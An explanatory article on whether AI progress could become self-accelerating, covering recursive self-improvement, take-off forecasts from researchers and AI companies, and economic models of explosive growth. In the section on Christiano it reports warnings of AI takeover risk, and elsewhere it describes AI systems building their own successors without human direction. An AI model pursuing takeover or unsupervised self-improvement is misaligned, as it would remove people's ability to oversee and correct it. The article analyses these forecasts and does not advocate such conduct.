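# Can AI reach exit velocity? The arguments for and against a near-term take-off

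## What exit velocity and take-off mean

AI exit velocity is an informal name for the point at which AI progress sustains or accelerates itself, instead of depending on ever more chips, money and human researchers. Take-off, an older and more common term, is the period in which AI goes from helping people with their work to far exceeding human ability. Most people who expect a take-off soon think it will begin inside the AI companies. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If those systems can take over the rest of the research, each generation might build a better successor sooner than people could. Researchers, economists and the AI companies disagree about whether that would lead to runaway progress and whether it could happen within the next few years.

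The term "exit velocity" is borrowed from rocketry, where the usual term is escape velocity, the lowest speed at which an object with its engine off will keep moving away from a planet forever. It has no settled meaning in AI, and the comparison is slightly misleading. A probe above escape velocity keeps slowing down under the planet's gravity, though never enough to fall back, whereas people who apply the term to AI usually mean progress that gets faster. A self-improving AI would also still need data centres and electricity, so its engine would never be off. The claim worth debating is that progress could keep accelerating even if the supply of data centres and electricity stopped growing.

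That is a claim about capability, or what AI systems can do. People also use "exit velocity" to talk about business growth. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew in the first three months of 2026 at a pace that would have multiplied it 81-fold over a full year. Todd thinks the pace is unlikely to last because there is not enough compute (computing power) to serve the demand. Some people mean growth in the whole economy. Economists call growth explosive when it is about ten times the usual rate in today's rich countries, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. An economy growing at 25 percent a year doubles in a little over three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent.

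Any one of these can happen without the others. A company can multiply its revenue by winning customers from a rival, with no acceleration in the technology. Capability can also accelerate with little effect on the economy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps improving at work with easily checked answers, such as optimising algorithms, but gains much less on the harder-to-check work that makes up most of the economy. The economy could also accelerate with little help from automated research, if better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues say the same loop runs inside a single firm, where revenue buys chips, and they regard it as clearly under way already. Revenue can therefore help raise capability, but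 revenue growth alone isn't evidence that gains in capability are producing further gains.

### Shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in each equal period of time, so that its doubling time stays constant. In ordinary talk "exponential" means "very fast", but exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account at fixed interest. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks.

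A quantity that doubles every 12 months grows to 32 times its original size in five years. If the first doubling takes 12 months but each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the second takes 9.6 months, the third about 7.7, and so on. All the intervals together add up to 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. In this model, infinitely many doublings happen before month 60, and the quantity has no finite value at that point.

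| Growth since the start | Month reached with a constant doubling time | Month reached when each doubling takes 20 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 | 12 |
| 4-fold | 24 | 21.6 |
| 32-fold | 60 | 40.3 |
| 1,024-fold | 120 | 53.6 |
| About 1 million-fold | 240 | 59.3 |

The curves are hard to tell apart for the first two years. At month 24, the accelerating quantity is about five times its starting value and the steady one is four times, a difference that a noisy measurement could easily hide. By the twentieth doubling, the accelerating quantity needs about five days to double again.

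Nobody should take the infinity literally, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that anyone working on such models does. A curve of this kind can fit well over a long range of capability and then fail near some limit, as exponential curves do. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* gives the standard example of Moore's Law, the long series of steady doublings in chip performance, which eventually hit physical limits on removing heat.

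Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential for ever without reaching infinity. Many models of self-improving AI start from the equation dA/dt = k × A^r, where A is the capability or efficiency of the AI, k is a constant and r sets how strongly the present level of A feeds its further growth. Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1 and exponential if r equals 1. If r is above 1, A always becomes infinite at some finite date, so the equation cannot describe growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. Ord shows that a different formula can. If A^r is replaced with A × log(A), A grows as the exponential of an exponential, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is finite on every date.

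Ord then adds that each round of improvement takes time, which the equation ignores. Someone, or something, has to design the successor, train it and put it to work. If this always takes at least a month, then at most sixty rounds fit into sixty months. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however enormous the gains per round. To reach infinity, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero length, and quickly. This happens in a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers in his model run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year, with the singularity after four years. Real chip factories would not keep up. Ord concludes that if a feedback loop of this kind accelerates at all, its growth will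 normally be faster than exponential but always finite. Such growth could still improve AI enormously in a short time.

The shape of the progress curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale used to rate players, but that scale is logarithmic. Ord notes that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The claim that "AI progress is exponential" is therefore not very informative unless its author names the unit.

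### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The idea behind take-off predates modern AI by decades. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

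Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, extended the argument in the 2000s and popularised the term recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In its least committal and most useful sense, RSI means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This leaves open whether progress then speeds up, holds steady or fades, but many people include an answer in their definition. Whitfill and Cunningham, two researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, found that some writers apply RSI to any feedback from AI to its own improvement, others require growth faster than exponential, and others require that no human take part. Anthropic, like the last group, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that "we are not there yet".

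So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether RSI has begun. Dean Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI but wrote *Iron Makes Iron* in a personal capacity, proposes splitting the term in two. In weak recursion, a technology helps make more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the rails for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball sees plenty of weak recursion in AI and almost no evidence of strong recursion. His distinction is about who directs the development, so it doesn't settle how fast progress will be. He expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anything so far.

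To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues drop RSI as a technical term and define narrower ones. AI research is *automatable* when AI can, by itself and at the same cost, make technological improvements that at least match those of human researchers. A company could reach that point and still employ people, because regulation required it or because organisations change slowly. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Of the terms in use, this is the closest to what "exit velocity" suggests. The paper reserves *intelligence explosion* for the extreme case in the table above, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

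None of these guarantees another. Machines that can do the design work might not cause an explosion, though Good thought they "unquestionably" would. A fully automated laboratory may produce a burst of progress that then fades if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if its work is delayed by a shortage of chips. Progress could also accelerate without full automation, if ever better AI helped a fixed staff of human researchers make more progress each year than the last. The acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model-building that suit it and then is held back by the parts that don't.

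Other writers use "intelligence explosion" far more loosely. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) it means years of progress compressed into months or less, with no infinity in sight. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* concedes that any exact threshold of speed is "fairly arbitrary". That is reasonable, but it does mean that an economist who denies an intelligence explosion and a safety researcher who predicts one may not be contradicting each other. (Many AI researchers do reject the notion outright, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) acknowledges.)

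### Fast and slow take-off

Arguments about take-off long focused on whether it would be fast or slow. In a fast take-off, which enthusiasts and critics both call "foom", a decisive advance carries AI from well below human level to far above it in months, days or even hours. In a slow take-off, mediocre AI speeds up research a little, better AI speeds it up more, and the world sees a great deal of useful and disruptive AI before anything superhuman arrives. The label "slow" can mislead, because it means gradual, and a gradual take-off can still be over in a few years. It may even bring powerful AI sooner, because the early systems speed up progress before the decisive advance would have come.

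Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, replaced the labels with a length of time. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), he measured take-off from when AI could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years.

The estimated length of a take-off depends on which tasks one counts. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research ahead of most other work, so by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research and speeding up progress. A take-off measured from 20 to 100 percent of AI research alone therefore starts earlier and lasts longer. By that measure, he put the chance of a take-off shorter than one year at about 10 percent, shorter than three years at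 about 30 percent, and shorter than ten years at about 70 percent.

Davidson's measure replaces a dispute over adjectives with one that evidence can inform. Its weakness is that it depends on the share of tasks AI could do, while we can only look up the share people have given it. The two may differ widely.

### How people measure progress

In practice, researchers track cruder indicators. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is how long a skilled human needs, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Anthropic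 keeps its own version, the AECI. Cunningham and colleagues name the time horizon and the ECI as the two common measures of capability and warn that both have flaws.

*Uplift* is how many times faster something goes with AI than without it, so an uplift figure is useful only if we know what is being sped up. Kwa (2026), also of METR, defines researcher uplift as the factor by which a researcher's total effective output rises, and stresses that writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. METR (2026) distinguished speed from value in a survey of people who use AI at work. Someone who builds a chart in a tenth of the time has gained a lot of speed, but little value if no one needed the chart.

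Speeding up researchers does not speed up AI progress in proportion, because research also has to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April 2026 about an Anthropic model, roughly estimates that staff who worked four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, though the exact figure is a best guess. Because the two numbers differ, it matters whether a reported uplift refers to the workers or to the research.

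### Four positions

There are roughly four positions on how AI will develop over the next few years. The first is that AI systems may soon automate AI research and set off a take-off, with years of progress happening in months. The second is that the runaway would happen in the wider economy, where AI and robots would produce the output that pays for more AI and robots, until growth reaches 20 or 30 percent a year. The third is that progress will be very fast but without a runaway. The futurist Ramez Naam takes this view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The fourth is that AI will transform work over decades, because firms, institutions and physical infrastructure change slowly however good the models become.

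## The case for a take-off within a few years

The case for a take-off within a few years begins with the claim that AI may take over AI research before most other skilled work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, inside a few companies that would gain a large advantage by automating it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, adds that much of the work has clear measures of success and that these companies hold unmatched data on how the research is done.

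The argument is mainly about software, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once. AI could also help design better chips, but manufacturers need years to turn a design into working data centres.

### How the loop would work

AI takes over the coding first. This has largely happened at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic says people still set the goals but no longer need to specify how to reach them.

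AI models are also getting better at running experiments. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was and are weak evidence about real training runs, so they are mainly useful for comparing one model with the next.

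Claude has also designed experiments. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

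The last step is choosing which experiments are worth running. Researchers call this skill "research taste", which includes knowing which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic's evidence here is thinner. It selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed various models the work so far, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the human's choice. This judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the human did badly. On 127 other moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the human's choice only about 20 percent of the time.

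Anthropic doesn't think the argument depends entirely on taste. It says paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before. A less cautious reading is that AI will eventually gain taste, as it has gained other abilities it once lacked.

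Once AI can do all of this, a company can add researchers by running more copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands. The paper illustrates why this difference might matter with the reverse case, in which cutting the number of researchers to a tenth of today's would probably slow AI progress dramatically.

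The enlarged workforce then looks for better algorithms. It might find a way to run the same AI researcher on half the computing power, so that the same data centre can run twice as many. Or it might find a better training method, so that the next generation has better ideas and makes fewer mistakes. Either way, the company gains research capacity without buying more chips, and it can use that capacity to look for the next improvement.

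Earlier technologies such as chips also helped to improve themselves, but people still did much of the work in each cycle, and the number of people was limited. In AI research, the share of work done by people could shrink towards zero. If research were fully automated, efficiency gains even at the present pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

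### The conditional version

The paper concludes that AI is on course to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, but says only that this *could* set off an intelligence explosion. It names four frictions that might prevent one and describes the evidence on most of them as weak.

Economists have studied diminishing returns more than any other obstacle to a take-off. In many fields, researchers have had to put in ever more work to keep progress steady. Estimates by Ho and Whitfill suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome this. If those estimates held and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, the estimates rest on limited data and stylised models.

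Researchers also need compute and data. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments with some success, though small experiments may still reveal little about large models. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. AI can partly make up for this by practising on problems with checkable answers, which suits AI research better than it suits biology, for example.

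Some tasks may prove hard to automate, and there is almost no evidence about which ones. Others take time. A large training run can last three months or more, however skilled its designers are. Companies can avoid this wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but it is unclear how much progress that allows.

They conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. They think the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. They give only one date, mid-2028, by which "tentative extrapolations" of recent trends suggest AI will carry out research projects lasting months.

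### Putting dates on the milestones

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, goes further and puts dates on the steps. It became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of a take-off. (At the time of publication, 2027 was the most likely single year in the authors' forecasts, but their medians were somewhat later.) The group has since replaced the scenario's forecasts with a computer model that includes these milestones:

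- An *automated coder* is an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher*, or SAR, is roughly what a company has when it would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could replace them with the best human team in the world, working without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could do all white-collar work.

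The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also forecasts superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. To predict when an automated coder will arrive, it needs an estimate of how much effective compute one would take. This estimate was first based on METR's time horizons. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend in time horizons will bend upwards.

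In August 2026 the group therefore added two other ways of making the estimate, AI revenue and coding uplift. It likes uplift best, and the idea behind it is simple enough to work through by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made software engineers at the leading companies 2 times as fast, that this excess doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

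5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the excess doubled every 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. If the doubling time stayed at 5 months but the present uplift were only 1.2, the date would be about May 2029.

Both inputs are uncertain. To estimate the present uplift, Kokotajlo weighed a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was biased downwards, against a survey of Anthropic staff with a geometric mean of 4. For the doubling time, he used Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At face value, that means a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the last survey coincided with an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

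Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the arrival of the automated coder, which the group found "somewhat encouraging". The forecasters' own dates varied more. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Eli Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

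Automating coding does not fully automate AI research, because somebody still has to decide what to try. The model therefore tracks research taste separately, and it reaches SAR when AI can do all the coding and its research taste matches that of the best human researchers.

### The November 2026 forecast

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. The group took the assessment to mean that AI was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research roughly estimates that this would require staff to work almost four times as fast as they would without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4 percent.

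Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
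| Extend the rising effect of each ECI point on research uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain a runaway | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line estimate assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation. The group presents this as a reason to take the result seriously, because the estimate is 2027 even without a stronger feedback loop. The full model includes the loop, which is partly why its date is earlier. That date moved later again when the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. The estimate based on staff reports could be too late or too early, since growth may be faster than exponential but the staff may be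 too optimistic. Most of these methods rely on measurements from a single company.

The forecasters' median dates for SAR now all fall between May and November 2027. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the group wants one. It calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because it thinks companies are not on track to make a SAR safe.

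The group published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It had not worked out why its August model had been so wrong. Even some sympathetic readers think the group has shifted its forecast too far. The blogger thezvi, who considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, puts the chance of a SAR that year at under 50 percent, "but not so far under".

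### Christiano and Cotra

Paul Christiano reached a similar view in the same weeks. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). His estimate implies that it will more likely take more than a year.

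In three public lectures that month, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He also said that any such number is "someone's subjective opinion", because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base it on.

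His argument rests partly on AI's progress in mathematics. He argued that the burst of new results AI produced in October 2026 surpassed the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he granted that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on scarce compute. But it also attracts far more money and attention. He accepts that progress must slow eventually but sees no evidence that it will within four years.

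Ajeya Cotra of METR said in November that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones. The word "naively" marks this as an extrapolation from a trend, not her forecast. She also said that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". She was firmer about the present. After reading her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy, she wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

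### What the companies say

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because research taste cannot come from more compute and data or because energy and chips run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic believes this is probably where things are heading. In the third, which it calls plausible if present trends continue, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace of progress depends on the supply of compute and how quickly the systems find new efficiencies. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his preferred year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027 in October 2026, citing new results on AI's scientific creativity and research judgement.

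In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which handles well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its own safety rules, making Astra the first model released outside the company to receive that rating. In one of the tests, therandomarchivist notes, Astra rewrote a small language model's training process and cut training time by an average of about 43 percent.

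Google has not published a comparable target, but its leaders have begun to use the same terms. Sergey Brin, its co-founder, said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", meaning that researchers and models were working together on the next models. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed them up further over the following year. Both men were describing what Dean Ball calls weak recursion, since people at Google still direct the work.

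### The argument as premises

The case for a take-off within a few years comes down to seven premises. Its holders do not all give them the same weight.

1. **AI will soon do almost all the coding at the leading companies.** This is the least disputed premise, although Lifland's long tail shows that even people who expect a take-off allow for a long delay.
2. **AI will also learn to choose experiments as well as the best human researchers.** Anthropic itself says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce that kind of judgement. In Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the objection is that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that AI can complete in real work.
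3. **AI is already speeding up AI progress substantially, and the effect is growing.** METR's report supports this for Anthropic. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models, as Mother Jones points out, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that extra compute for experiments explains part of Anthropic's gain.
4. **A much larger AI workforce can speed up research even if the supply of chips stays fixed.** Critics reply that experiments need compute and time as well as researchers.
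5. **Each round of improvement makes the next one come at least as fast.** Economists and forecasters dispute this more than anything else in the argument, because improvements may become harder to find faster than the workforce grows.
6. **AI that surpasses people at AI research will soon surpass them at most other work.** Tadepalli considers this the main point of disagreement about superintelligence. Sceptics think that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields, and METR's report does not address the question.
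7. **Nobody slows the process down on purpose.** The forecasts assume this, but Christiano and the AI Futures Project are both arguing for a slowdown.

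## The case for explosive growth through the wider economy

Some researchers doubt that software research alone could set off runaway AI progress, but think AI could bring explosive growth to the whole economy. They argue that AI would first have to take over a large share of the world's ordinary work. The extra output would then pay for more chips, robots, power stations and factories.

The best-known proponents are Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI. They have a commercial interest in the outcome because they later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that expecting an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time. Erdil gave the example of the light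 bulb, which is simple in principle, but Edison had to try many filaments and then build power stations and lines because American homes had no electricity.

### What the growth rates mean

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive when the world's yearly output is more than 30 percent above its highest previous level. Using the previous peak excludes rebounds from disasters. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

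| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

Rich countries grow at about 2 percent a year. China sustained about 10 percent for a long period while catching up with them, and briefly reached about 15. No large economy has come near 30 percent.

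### Three routes to explosive growth

Companies can use their profits to buy more machines, but not to increase the total number of human workers. Economists therefore call machines an *accumulable* input and human labour a non-accumulable one. AI that could do people's jobs would make labour accumulable too, and Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments all depend on this.

Their first argument is about increasing returns. They write output as Y = A × K^β, where K is everything that investment can buy, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find. Estimates from American data by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that A eventually rises as research effort to the power of 0.32, so doubling the effort improves technology by about 25 percent. If the economy also doubles its machines and AI workers, and this alone doubles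 output (β = 1), total output rises to about 2.5 times its previous level. The economy can then invest 2.5 times as much, so the next doubling comes sooner.

The loop accelerates whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so it would work even if doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by only a little over 60 percent. It breaks with human workers because a richer economy doesn't automatically produce more people. Erdil and Besiroglu think the same theory explains why growth sped up over the long stretch of history when more output could support a larger population, and why it stopped speeding up as population growth slowed. They admit that data on the distant past are disputed and that institutions may explain more than the theory allows.

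The second argument needs no new technology. AI workers could simply become so numerous that output grows explosively. In a standard model with fixed technology, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated the cost from the computing power of a human brain, about 10^15 operations per second, which came to roughly $15,000 at 2023 prices. The economy would then need to save about 20 percent of its output, as Western countries have often done.

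The result is sensitive to that estimate. If the brain does ten times as much computing, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Falling chip prices would reduce this cost, and the price of a given level of performance was halving about every two and a half years. But the calculation leaves out robot bodies. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be over 80 percent. Robots may get much cheaper as production grows, and many jobs don't need one, but the argument is stronger for office work than for physical work such as plumbing.

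The third argument is that AI could cause a one-time surge in output. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of tasks almost free. People can then move to the remaining 10 percent, giving each of those tasks ten times as much labour. The almost unlimited supply of everything else also makes that labour more productive, by an amount that depends on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Erdil and Besiroglu find that output rises a hundredfold in total if they assume a middling value for this ease of substitution. If the rise happened within about 17 years, growth would average at least 30 percent a year over that period, even if it later returned to normal.

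They trust this argument least. It assumes practically unlimited AI labour, but they estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Nobody knows what share of tasks would be hard to automate. The surge could also be spread over so many years that growth was not explosive in any of them.

### Their answers to the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

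| Objection | Rating | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Unlikely | The gains are so large that lasting worldwide restrictions would be hard to keep up |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Unlikely | There is room for output to grow about a hundredfold first |
| Automation will be slow | Unlikely | The last tasks that AI takes over bring the largest gains |
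| AI will be too unreliable to deploy widely | Unlikely | A large share of tasks would have to stay with people |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Unlikely | Past revisions to GDP show little systematic bias |
| Research will be harder than expected | Very unlikely | A growing AI workforce may be enough without it |
| People will prefer human providers | Very unlikely | This probably applies to only 5 to 10 percent of tasks |
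| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets limits | Very unlikely | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

They expect regulation to resemble the control of nuclear weapons, which has slowed their spread without stopping it, more than the control of nuclear power. They also point to England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out of the country from the 1780s, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s.

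The objection about slow automation is harder to dismiss. If AI eventually raised output ten-thousandfold, but evenly over 80 years, growth would average about 12 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the slowest plausible transition would take about 30 to 40 years, and that growth wouldn't be steady. Tasks that still need people limit output in the rest of the economy, so automating the last of them makes output rise sharply.

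Their reply on human-only tasks has a smaller margin than they suggest. In their pessimistic case, people still do 25 percent of tasks, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Output still rises eightfold, which they describe as roughly tenfold and enough for explosive growth if it happens within a decade. But an eightfold rise over ten years averages only 23 percent a year. To average 30 percent, it would have to happen within about eight years.

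Even if each objection to explosive growth is unlikely to hold, it can still be likely that at least one does. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the objections overlap, because many depend on the same unknowns, such as how easily the economy can work around a missing input. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonably low. In their introduction, however, they give the same even odds to such AI arriving and then causing explosive growth. The two estimates are consistent only if they regard its arrival as close to certain.

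### The GATE model

Epoch AI later built a computer simulation of this kind of growth, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. In the model, investment buys more and better chips and improves algorithms. The resulting AI takes over more tasks and raises output, some of which is reinvested. The model also accounts for how the tasks that AI cannot yet do slow growth.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how little automation it took to speed up growth. With the model's default settings, growth could pass 20 percent a year when AI had automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. For growth to pass 30 percent a year, AI had to automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

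The default settings also produced growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. To slow the model down, they assumed that developers captured only part of the value of their research, that investors were unsure how much work AI could ever automate, and that workers whose tasks AI took over could not move to other tasks. With all three changes, when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, growth was still 12 percent a year, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around when AI could do every task.

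GATE also calculates how much the world should invest in AI. Its figure for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The figure is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would direct much of that to AI. Adding the first two of the three changes lowered the figure only to about 15 percent of world output.

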